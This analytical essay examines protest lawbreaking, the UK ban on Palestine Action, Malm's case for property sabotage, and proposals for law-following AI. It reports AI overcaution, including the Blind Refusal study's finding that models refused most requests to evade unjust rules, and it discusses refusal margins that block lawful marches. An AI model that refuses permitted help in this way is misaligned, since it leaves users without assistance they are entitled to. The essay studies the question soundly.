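In June 2025 Palestine Action activists broke into a Royal Air Force base and damaged two planes with paint. The government banned the group as a terrorist organisation from 5 July. The definition of terrorism in British law includes serious damage to property intended to advance a political cause by influencing the government. Officials told the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, that they knew of no earlier ban based on property damage.

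The ban on Palestine Action made it a crime to belong to the group or invite support for it, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Displaying a sign that suggests support can bring up to six months in prison. Peacefully holding up such a sign was lawful on 4 July but could lead to arrest the next day. Police had arrested more than 3,000 people by November 2026, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026).

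The courts have disagreed about whether the ban on Palestine Action is lawful. In February 2026 the Divisional Court ruled in *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) that the ban was disproportionate, because very few of the group's actions amounted to terrorism and prosecutors could use ordinary criminal law against all of them. But the judges rejected the claim that Palestine Action practised civil disobedience, because it promoted its cause through crime and encouraged others to commit crimes.

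In June the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Ammori v SSHD* (2026). It accepted that fear of prosecution might deter people from lawful protest for Palestinians, but gave more weight to national security and to a campaign it described as covert and escalating. Officials had told Cooper that the group had carried out 158 actions since August 2024, and that 28 of them (18%) had caused significant damage. By the time of the judgment, over 700 cases under terrorism law were waiting in the criminal courts.

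Huda Ammori, a co-founder of the group, then appealed to the Supreme Court. Her lawyers argued that officials had assessed only three of the group's 385 actions over five years as terrorism. The government answered that serious damage to property can be terrorism even if nobody intends to endanger life. The judges reserved their decision on 5 November 2026, which left the ban in force.

The ban has not ended public support for the group, according to Al-Monitor's *Fight over pro-Palestinian group ban heads to UK's highest court* (2026). The mass arrests may have drawn in people who object to the ban more than they admire the sabotage. But defending the group's right to exist leaves supporters less time to press its original demand, and Elbit still operates in Britain.

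### Harsh laws without sabotage

Governments also punish disruption that damages nothing. After road blockades by climate groups, Parliament passed the Public Order Act 2023, which created offences for protesters who attach themselves to objects or interfere with major roads and railways. In 2024 a judge sentenced five people who had planned Just Stop Oil's M25 protest to four or five years in prison, although the Court of Appeal later shortened the terms. The original terms were close to the shortest sentence for the Bristol break-in. Sabotage therefore does not explain all repression of protest, and a movement that leaves property alone may still face repression.

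It is also unclear how much punishment deters activists. *Understanding the growing radical flank of the climate movement* (Fisher and Renaghan, 2023) reports a survey of 60 American activists connected to groups that used nonviolent civil disobedience. Fisher and Renaghan doubted that prosecuting one group or jailing one activist would stop such protest. But the survey covered people who were still active, so it can't show how many others had already quit because of the threat of prison.

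### Malm's argument for destroying property

The Swedish scholar Andreas Malm made the best-known recent case for sabotage in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), a political argument that contains no instructions. He starts from the fact that decades of climate protest have not stopped companies from building equipment that will burn fossil fuels for another 40 years. He argues that the climate movement has kept to strict nonviolence because its members misremember history, citing the suffragettes and the civil rights movement as proof that peaceful protest wins but leaving out the arson and the riots.

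Malm rejects hurting people. He accepts that destroying property is also a form of violence, but considers it far less serious. He proposes that activists damage new fossil fuel installations and the luxury goods of rich polluters, while sparing what poor people need to live. The damage is meant to deter investors from projects they expect saboteurs to attack, and to make the demands of the peaceful majority easier for governments to accept by comparison. The second is a radical flank effect, which experiments suggest is small where it exists.

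A hypothetical pipeline shows what the first would require. Suppose it costs $1 billion to build and earns $80 million a year, a return of 8%. If sabotage adds $5 million a year in repairs, guards and insurance, the return becomes

(80 − 5) / 1,000 = 7.5%.

Investors who would accept a 7% return would still build the project. To stop them, saboteurs would have to impose costs of more than $10 million a year, and investors would have to expect those costs before construction began.

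Actual sabotage has fallen well short of that. In 2016 and 2017 two American activists, Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, repeatedly damaged the Dakota Access Pipeline, a case that Malm discusses with approval. A court ordered Reznicek to pay about $3.2 million in compensation, less than 0.1% of the pipeline's $3.8 billion cost. Oil began to flow through the pipeline in June 2017. Reznicek was sentenced to eight years in prison and Montoya to six.

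Malm argues that isolated saboteurs achieve little. He says the American earth liberation groups accomplished almost nothing with their attacks because they had no mass movement around them. This is a fair reading of their record, but it makes the theory harder to test, since any failure can be blamed on a movement that was too small. A mass movement also has more to lose from a crackdown. In *How to Blow Up a Movement*, a 2021 review in Canadian Dimension, James Wilt objected that Malm neglects how the state would respond. The state's response to Palestine Action has since extended to the group's supporters.

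When saboteurs stop one pipeline, other producers can sell more oil, and if supply does fall, higher fuel prices may turn voters against the cause. Saboteurs who target only property also find it hard to avoid hurting people, as the burned postmen and the injured sergeant show. Malm can reply that fossil fuels already kill people and that inaction has victims too. That may justify accepting greater risks, but only if sabotage reduces emissions, which is disputed.

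### Why famous cases can't give an average

Historians choose which campaigns to write about partly by how they ended. Suppose 20 of 100 sabotage campaigns won. If historians are much more likely to study the winners, wins will probably make up more than 20% of the campaigns they describe.

| | Won | Lost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All campaigns | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Chance that someone writes about one | 80% | 10% | |
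| Campaigns in the books | 16 | 8 | 67% |

In this example, sabotage fails four times out of five, but someone who read every book would conclude that it usually works. The record can also make sabotage look less successful than it is, because police and courts keep detailed files on the saboteurs they catch, while a company that quietly drops a project after an attack has good reason not to say so.

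Because of secrecy, the evidence is uncertain even in well-known cases. Historians still do not know how many houses the suffragettes destroyed, according to The Country Seat, and Bearman's count relies on what the WSPU chose to print. The later habit of playing down the violence began with the suffragettes themselves, according to Time magazine. The Divisional Court found that Ammori's side had provided "surprisingly little information" about Palestine Action's membership and structure, and concluded that this was deliberate. Much of what we know about the cell behind the Vail fire comes from members who were bargaining for shorter sentences.

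## What an AI limited to lawful help would do for a protest campaign

A law-following AI would refuse to help plan an arson attack, but it could do much of the work of a campaign built around a sit-in. How much depends on which laws it must follow, and on whether its rules cover only its own acts or also the acts of the people it helps.

### The proposal for law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that AI agents serve their users loyally, but only within the law. It defines these agents as systems that can do anything on a computer as competently as a human expert. It warns against "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever that serves their user and they expect to get away with it.

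They care most that an agent obeys the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, but they don't think it must obey every law. The law against murder matters far more to them than the law against jaywalking. A sit-in falls somewhere in between, while marching without a permit is closer to jaywalking. Because trespass is one of the oldest torts and often a crime as well, an agent bound by these laws would probably refuse to take part in a sit-in.

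O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for requiring AI agents to follow the law is strongest for agents that work for governments. An aspiring dictator now needs soldiers, police and civil servants, who may refuse orders, and AI agents that never refused would remove that obstacle. Protesters would benefit from this requirement, since a police department's law-following agent would refuse to fabricate evidence against them. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which requirements would be justified for private users' agents, so their proposal leaves open whether a protest organiser's AI assistant should have to follow the law at all.

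### Unjust laws and useful disobedience

Some proponents of limiting AI to lawful help accept that the law is an imperfect moral guide. They still prefer it to values chosen by an AI company, because elected legislatures make it, people widely agree on its sources, and courts can settle disputes about it. They don't argue that the law should be the only constraint on AI, or that AI should avoid moral reasoning.

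The argument that people should obey laws because they were made by elected governments is weakest when the law keeps people from voting. In Mississippi in 1960, officials kept nearly all Black residents off the electoral roll, so this argument gave those residents no reason to obey the state's segregation laws.

In their research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues write that "some amount of disobedience is likely necessary for the evolution of legal systems". They therefore doubt that an agent should avoid every action it thinks may be illegal. This could allow help with a peaceful trespass, but someone would have to decide which offences qualify. If the AI company decided, its own moral views would again determine what the agent did, which O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid.

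It is also unclear how an agent should act when the law is in dispute. One proposed option is for it to predict how a court would rule. In Birmingham in 1963, an agent that foresaw the Supreme Court's later rulings could have helped plan a march without a permit, but not one that defied a judge's injunction. An agent that deferred to Alabama's highest court would have refused to help from the start.

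*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main themes of a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025, where more than forty scholars discussed the proposal. Those themes do not include civil disobedience or unjust laws, but some of the objections apply to protest. One is that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. Another is that automatic compliance could give force to rules that officials rarely enforce. For example, if a group filed its permit application a day late and the police didn't mind, an AI agent that refused to print the group's leaflets would be stricter than the police.

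The workshop proceedings also discuss the risk of discrimination. An agent might learn, without anyone intending it, to refuse men's requests more often than women's because men commit more violent crime. The same could happen with race. In Manekin and Mitts's experiments, people rated the same march as more violent when the protesters belonged to a minority, and a model that learned such judgments might refuse minority organisers more often.

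### The AI's own acts and its users' acts

Forbidding an AI to break the law is different from forbidding it to help users break the law. An agent that forged a visitor's pass to get protesters into an office would itself break the law. If the agent only told a user when the office opens, it would do nothing illegal, even if the user later trespassed there.

The two rules overlap because helping with a crime can itself be a crime. American prosecutors generally have to prove that the helper wanted the crime to succeed, a requirement that is hard to apply to a machine. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest one solution for such cases, which is to ask what a reasonable person with the same information would have expected. By that test, an agent that knew about a planned trespass and drew up the schedule might be breaking the law even if it never entered the building.

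AI companies have used both kinds of rule. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, published in 2024 with the first version of its guidelines for its models, includes the rule that a model "should not promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". In its example, the model should refuse a user who asks how to get away with shoplifting. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that version, objects that explaining in general terms how to do something illegal is normally protected speech in the United States. That is a commentator's view, not a court's, and a company may refuse to give information that the law allows.

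By February 2025 the corresponding rule, as O'Keefe and colleagues quote it, was that models "must not engage in illegal activity", including by producing illegal content or directly taking illegal actions. It no longer included the words "promote" and "facilitate", but other rules can still forbid OpenAI's models from helping lawbreakers. OpenAI revised the guidelines again in August 2026. The main changes it announced in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and honesty about a model's limits.

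In its 2023 constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic asked for the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". That wording would cover planning a sit-in. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a much longer constitution, which lists the rule of law as one of many values for Claude to weigh, along with political freedom and personal autonomy. A model that weighs values can treat a sit-in differently from a burglary, but its refusals will be harder for users to predict.

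In September 2026, Microsoft released a 37-page draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The code is meant to keep people in control of advanced AI and to guide the development of Microsoft's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). THE Journal reported that month that the code requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. That requirement limits how a model carries out a task, but doesn't by itself settle whether the model may advise someone planning a sit-in.

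### Sorting the work of a sit-in

Suppose twelve tenants plan to sit in the lobby of their landlord's office until the police carry them out, which is criminal trespass in their city. They ask an AI system for help, and its rules forbid breaking the law or helping others break it.

| Task | Likely response |
|---|---|
| Summarise the history of sit-ins and the landlord's eviction record | Helps |
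| Explain trespass law, likely penalties and rights on arrest | Helps |
| Apply for a permit for a rally on the pavement outside | Helps |
| Brief reporters on the evictions and draft demands to the landlord | Helps |
| Raise money for the tenants' association | Helps |
| Find lawyers and prepare a defence after the arrests | Helps |
| Train people to stay calm when others insult or push them | Probably helps |
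| Raise bail money before the sit-in | Doubtful |
| Advise on keeping the fire exits clear during the sit-in | Doubtful |
| Write a leaflet inviting people to join the sit-in | Probably refuses |
| Work out when the lobby is unguarded and who should sit where | Refuses |
| Make a false appointment to get the tenants inside | Refuses |

Helping with the tenants' legal defence is lawful even if they are plainly guilty, because people accused of a crime are entitled to a defence. Training in nonviolence is usually lawful too, since people at a permitted march may also need to stay calm under attack. But if the tenants rehearse refusing to leave this particular lobby, they are preparing to commit the offence.

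Whether general information counts as help with an offence depends largely on what the system knows about the user's plans. Anyone may ask when an office opens, but if the organiser has already described the sit-in, the answer helps the tenants choose when to trespass. A strict system would therefore give more help to people who hide their purpose than to people who state it, although those who practise civil disobedience usually act openly and accept arrest. It could also make a sit-in more dangerous, because the tenants may go ahead without advice on fire exits.

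For a simple sit-in, the part the AI would refuse to help with may be the easiest. The four students who began the Greensboro sit-in had to enter a store, sit down and stay. A campaign needs far more work on training, money, lawyers and negotiation, most of which is lawful. A group planning a protest like Just Stop Oil's on the M25, where supporters had to work out how to climb the gantries, would lose more of the help it needed.

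### How the line moves with place and time

An AI limited to lawful help could help an Italian worker organise a strike against a pension law, but would refuse the same request from a German worker. The law can also change overnight. An AI system could lawfully have written a leaflet supporting Palestine Action for a user in London on 4 July 2025, but not on 5 July, when the ban took effect. So even press work, which seems lawful in the table, can become illegal.

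It also matters whether the rules cover civil wrongs as well as crimes. In England, staying in a private lobby after the owner asks you to leave is usually a civil wrong, but it can become the crime of aggravated trespass if you mean to disrupt the business. A system that refused help only with crimes might assist the tenants if they planned to sit quietly in a corner, but not if they planned to block the reception desk. A system that also applied basic tort law would refuse in both cases.

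An AI company with users in many countries would have to find out where each user is or apply one standard to everyone. O'Keefe and colleagues base the law's legitimacy on democratic government, so that part of their argument doesn't support obeying a dictatorship's ban on opposition rallies.

### How often models refuse to help break unjust rules

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether AI models distinguish rules that deserve obedience from rules that don't. They used an AI model to write 1,290 requests from imaginary users who wanted to get around a rule. In most, the rule was unjust, came from an illegitimate authority, was unfairly applied or had a justified exception. The rest were controls, in which the rule was fair. Automated checks removed non-control cases in which a reasonable, politically moderate person might have defended the rule.

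The researchers sent the requests to 18 model versions from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They then used another model to judge whether each reply contained advice the user could act on. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these judgments and agreed with nearly all of them.

| Type of request | Replies with usable help |
|---|---|
| Fair rule (control) | 4.2% |
| Rule that did not deserve obedience, all types | 24.6% |
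| Illegitimate authority | 32.9% |
| Justified exception, including civil disobedience | 22.7% |

The models therefore failed to help with 75.4% of requests to evade rules that did not deserve obedience. Some requests called for information that could itself be dangerous, such as how to break into computers. When the researchers left these out, models still refused 59.6% of the time.

In 57.5% of replies about undeserving rules, the models considered whether the user had good reason to disobey, but they often refused anyway. Grok 4 was the most helpful, assisting with 58% of requests about undeserving rules, but it also helped users evade fair rules in 33.5% of the control cases. The most restrictive version of GPT-5.4 mini helped with only 7.7% of requests about undeserving rules.

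These rates don't show how much help a protest campaign would lose. The researchers excluded requests for lawful help, such as drafting a complaint. They also counted a reply as a refusal if it offered only sympathy or lawful alternatives, though an organiser might find those alternatives useful. Civil disobedience was just one of 13 kinds of justified exception, so the 22.7% is not a rate for sit-ins. Companies have also released newer models since the test.

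Only about a fifth of the requests concerned rules made by governments. The rest involved employers, landlords, schools, clubs and other private bodies, whose rules people can often break without breaking the law. A model that refuses to help in such cases is stricter than a law-following AI needs to be. For instance, a tenant whose landlord bans posters may get no help putting up a protest poster, even where the law protects the tenant's right to do so.

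Pattison and colleagues also worry that, over time, the public will lose a source of new advice on getting around bad rules. People have long shared such advice in public forums, where others could find it later. If they ask AI systems instead and the systems refuse, that shared knowledge will stop growing, even for people who never use AI.

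## Estimating the moral change that lawful-only AI would forgo

Researchers have not measured how much moral change society would forgo if AI systems helped only with lawful activity. Studies of protest cover part of the question, because they ask what lawbreaking achieved for people who organised it without AI. The rest depends on whether future protesters will need AI for the unlawful part of their work, and on where else they could get help. One rough way to combine these questions is to multiply four quantities:

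share forgone = *s* × *d* × *a* × (1 − *r*)

Here *s* is the share of moral change that came through campaigns that broke the law, and *d* is the share of those campaigns' effect that was due to the lawbreaking. The variable *a* is the share of the unlawful work that campaigners would need AI help for, and *r* is the share of that help that people or other tools would supply anyway. The formula only organises the question, and all the inputs below are illustrative.

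### Three illustrative cases

Suppose history contains 100 equally important moral reforms. In a middle case, 50 of them came through campaigns that broke the law, and the lawbreaking accounts for 40% of what those campaigns achieved, or the equivalent of 20 reforms. If similar campaigns in future need AI for 30% of their unlawful work, the equivalent of 6 reforms depends on AI help. If people and other tools replace half of that help, society forgoes the equivalent of 3 reforms out of the 100.

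| Input | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*: change through campaigns with lawbreaking | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| *d*: part of their effect due to lawbreaking | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| *a*: unlawful work that needs AI help | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| *r*: help available elsewhere | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Share forgone** | **0.06%** | **3%** | **about 40%** |

The high result is about 670 times the low one, though all the inputs are defensible. Much of the spread comes from *a* and *r*. The next table shows this by varying two inputs at a time and holding the other two at their middle values.

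| Inputs that move from low to high | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|
| *s* and *d* | 0.45% | 8.4% |
| *a* and *r* | 0.4% | 14.4% |

Even if historians and social scientists agreed on exactly how much lawbreaking had achieved, the answer could still vary by a factor of 36.

### What protest research can narrow

Protest research bears mainly on *d*. Biggs and Andrews's estimate implies that an early lunch-counter sit-in could raise a city's chance of desegregating from 10% to about 35%. On those figures, the sit-in campaign accounts for 25 of the 35 points, or 71%. This is probably too high for *d*, because the campaigns also included lawful boycotts and pickets. In Germany, concern about the climate rose by 1.62 points after confrontational protests and 0.98 points after climate strikes. Taken at face value, the gap would make *d*

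(1.62 − 0.98) / 1.62 ≈ 0.4,

but the gap was not statistically significant, so the true value could be zero.

*s* is harder to estimate, because the main protest datasets don't record legality and moral change has no agreed unit. The estimate also depends on how much lawbreaking a campaign must involve to count. If one arrest is enough, nearly every large movement qualifies and *s* is high, but *d* is lower, because lawbreaking was a minor part of the work in many of those movements.

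Multiplying averages can also understate the share forgone. Groups with no allies in government may depend most on lawbreaking, and they may also have the least money for staff and so need AI most. Suppose half the campaigns have a *d* of 0.7 and an *a* of 0.5, and the other half have 0.1 for both. The averages are 0.4 and 0.3, as in the middle case, but the share forgone is 4.5% instead of 3%.

### When lawbreaking hurts the cause

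If a campaign would have achieved more without breaking the law, *d* is negative. Suppose a movement gains 4 points of public support in a year when some of its members riot, and would have gained 5 points without the riot. Then

*d* = (4 − 5) / 4 = −0.25.

An AI system that refuses to help with such violence may spare the movement some harm, since Wasow found that riots in the 1960s reduced white votes for the Democrats. The calculation below therefore separates violent from nonviolent lawbreaking. The split is hypothetical and keeps *a* and *r* at their middle values.

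| | Nonviolent lawbreaking | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| *d* | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Share forgone if AI refuses to help | 2.6% | −0.6% |

With these numbers, a system that refused to help with either would forgo about 2% on balance, while one that refused only violence would leave society slightly better off. However, it isn't settled whether violence helps or hurts, since support for school funding rose near the 1992 Los Angeles riot. Refusals would also prevent few riots, because people rarely plan them, but would matter more for an arson campaign, which takes planning.

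### What lawful help could add

AI can also make lawful protest stronger, which may offset part of the loss. *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, 2025) reports on a Harvard workshop where activists, social scientists and technologists suggested using AI for background research, messages tailored to different audiences, and cheaper training in nonviolent methods. One participant said Russian activists had used AI to scan millions of hours of video from polling stations in the 2018 elections and found likely cases of ballot stuffing. *The First Mass Protest on Threads* (2026), a study of Taiwan's Bluebird movement, notes that anyone with a smartphone can now make high-quality images in seconds at almost no cost.

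In the middle case, society forgoes 3 reforms in 100. If lawful protest produced 60 of the 100, AI would have to make it 5% more effective to make up for the loss. In the high case, society forgoes 40 reforms. Lawbreaking accounts for 56 of the 100, which leaves at most 44 for lawful protest, so AI would have to make lawful protest about 92% more effective to make up for the loss.

Lawful help from AI makes society better off than it would be without AI, but a system that also helped with sit-ins could give the same lawful help. Lawful help can therefore make up for what the restriction forgoes only if a refusal leads people to put their effort into lawful protest instead. Tenants who can't get a plan for occupying a lobby may accept help with a rally outside, and the rally may or may not win as much.

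Opponents can also use AI, and they can withhold data. After the Russian activists published their findings, the government stopped releasing the polling-station video. Chenoweth also treats the effect of AI on movements' success as an open question, so any figure for the offset is a guess.

### Past sit-ins needed no machine

The argument for a low estimate starts from the lunch-counter sit-ins of 1960, when students found recruits, trained them and raised bail without AI. Later protesters can presumably do the same when an AI system refuses to help, so *r* should be close to 1.

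Protesters also have other tools. The Ash Center's *Using AI Now to Improve Movements Effectiveness*, a guide for activists, lists free models from several companies and says that many people recommend open-source ones for greater control over security and transparency. People can run these models on their own machines and alter them, including what they refuse. Refusals vary widely even among commercial models, as Pattison and colleagues found, so someone refused by one company's model may get an answer from another's.

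There is also some evidence that *a* is low at present. *AI Usage and Attitudes in the Climate Movement* (Pollex, 2026) surveyed 152 people, most of whom worked for American climate organisations. A quarter used AI at work at least once a day, and a third never used it. They generally saw it as a way to save time or process data, not as an organising tool. One respondent wrote that people trusted their organisation "because we are people first".

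Other movements may use AI more than the survey suggests, because climate advocates have a particular reason to avoid it. Many of them campaign against data centres, and 83% of respondents worried about the environmental effects of advocates using AI. The survey also covered staff, funders and academics, not people preparing to break the law.

### If AI comes to do the organising

The argument for a high estimate is that the past is a poor guide once campaigners have built their work around AI. An organiser who has always used software to recruit volunteers, assign roles and adjust plans may not know how to do these things by hand, and neither may anyone else in the group. Then *a* rises, because more of the work is done with AI, and *r* falls, because fewer people can take over. One of Pollex's respondents already feared that overuse would lead people to stop doing their own analysis. Pattison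 and colleagues' worry about public forums also supports a high estimate, because written advice on getting around bad rules may become scarcer.

Competition could also raise *a*. If the police use AI to predict where a blockade will form, protesters who plan without AI may be too slow, even if their methods would have worked in 1960. Participants in the Harvard workshop thought AI could help movements track police responses and adapt their timing and routes. A lawful-only system would probably refuse to do this for an illegal blockade.

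Protesters may also become less able to turn to other AI tools for help. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects developers to build many AI agents on a handful of base models, which would make the agents' behaviour highly correlated. Kolt is concerned with agents that write and interpret law, but the same concentration would mean that a protester refused by one AI tool would be refused by many others.

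The law could remove the remaining options. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether merely possessing an agent that is not law-following should be illegal. They also discuss chips that would run only agents certified as law-following, though their example is a rule for government computers. If legislators required such chips everywhere, people could no longer get unlawful help by downloading an open model.

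The table shows how the estimate could change over time, with *s* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.4 throughout.

| What campaigners use AI for | *a* | *r* | Share forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly office work | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| A good part of their planning | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3% |
| Most of their organising | 0.8 | 0.2 | 13% |

Both arguments can therefore be right about different periods. The argument from past sit-ins is convincing for the present, but it gives little reason to expect *r* to stay high. Simple sit-ins will probably remain possible without AI, while more elaborate actions are more likely to depend on it. The formula assumes that losing 30% of the help reduces the effect by 30%, but a group that can't work out how to climb a motorway gantry safely may have to cancel the whole protest.

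### Does the law need people to break it?

Legal scholars have long debated a more extreme possibility, in which technology makes it impossible to break the law. A 2010 post from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, summarised Jonathan Zittrain's fear that perfect enforcement would lock in mistakes and Lawrence Lessig's point that civil disobedience is impossible if nobody can perform the forbidden act. The post suggests that Rosa Parks would never have reached the front of the bus, and that the tax Henry David Thoreau refused to pay would have been deducted from his wages.

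In *The right to break the law?*, Custers (2023) makes the argument by analogy with evolution. A species adapts because its members vary and some variants survive better than others. In a legal system, people who break a rule supply the variation, and legislators and courts select when they decide whether to keep the rule. Many Western countries, for example, stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s, and many later repealed them. If everyone always complies, officials may not notice that a rule has become unfair.

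Parliament can also change a bad law, but Custers notes that under apartheid in South Africa and segregation in the United States, the procedures for changing the rules were unfair too. In such cases, the people who suffer under a rule often can't get a hearing without some disobedience.

Courts may also need someone to break a law before they can review it. The Supreme Court could rule on the Rock Hill sit-in only because the police had arrested someone. Kolt worries that AI systems that detect and punish every minor offence would end civil disobedience, and that people who want to challenge a law might be penalised before a court could hear them. The philosopher Seth Lazar writes in *Lecture I* (2024) that one of the law's accidental virtues is that people can always disobey it, even if the consequences are severe.

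An AI system that only refuses to help is much less restrictive than perfect prevention. Under perfect prevention nobody can sit at the counter, so *a* is 1, *r* is 0, and the share forgone is *s* × *d*. With the middle values that is 20%, compared with 3% when AI only refuses to help. Lawful-only AI would approach the limit described in the scholarship on perfect enforcement only if people could do almost nothing without it.

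Custers's argument does point to a loss that the formula misses, because the formula covers only organised campaigns. Laws such as those on blasphemy also lose force because many individuals quietly ignore them. If people came to rely on AI for everyday tasks and it refused whenever a task broke a rule, there would be less of this quiet disobedience.

An AI limited to lawful help might also refuse some lawful requests. Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, considers a device that would stop a car from starting if the driver had drunk too much, and recommends setting it slightly below the legal limit. This would stop some people who could lawfully drive, which Rich thinks acceptable because even they pose some danger. If an AI company left a similar margin for error, its system would sometimes refuse to help with a lawful march, and the formula omits that loss too.

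### Objections to the perfect-enforcement argument

Most lawbreaking does nothing to improve the law. *Position* (2026), a paper on what values AI should follow, argues that most of it is self-interested and harms others, as fraud, theft, bribery and intimidation do. Custers also accepts that departures from the rules are usually not improvements. Illegal protest tactics have also served causes that later generations judged wrong, as when white crowds broke the law to keep Black children out of desegregated schools. A full assessment of lawful-only AI would have to weigh the harm it prevents against the reforms it forgoes.

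Strict enforcement can also lead to reform by itself. Rich expects that a device that stopped even borderline drink-driving would meet political resistance, and that the debate could bring the criminal law closer to what society thinks is wrong. For the same reason, a speed limit that everyone had to obey might not last long. But this works only if the people who suffer under a rule have political power, which Black residents of Mississippi in 1960 lacked.

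Even scholars who want to leave room for disobedience rarely argue that people should be free to choose which laws to obey. Custers rejects a right to break the law and would instead let police officers and judges overlook some offences, provided they explain why. Thomas (2024) similarly argues, in *Does the State Have an Obligation Not to Enforce the Law?*, that the state has a duty not to enforce the law maximally.

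That solution doesn't transfer easily to AI. A police officer who finds twelve tenants sitting in a lobby can decide to leave them alone, and a judge can let them off with a warning. If an AI system refuses to help and the tenants give up, the officer and the judge never get to make those choices. O'Keefe and colleagues, who cite Custers on the value of some disobedience, have not said which offences an AI system should assist. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, accepts that some civil disobedience is morally desirable but leaves open whether AI systems should give effect to unjust laws.
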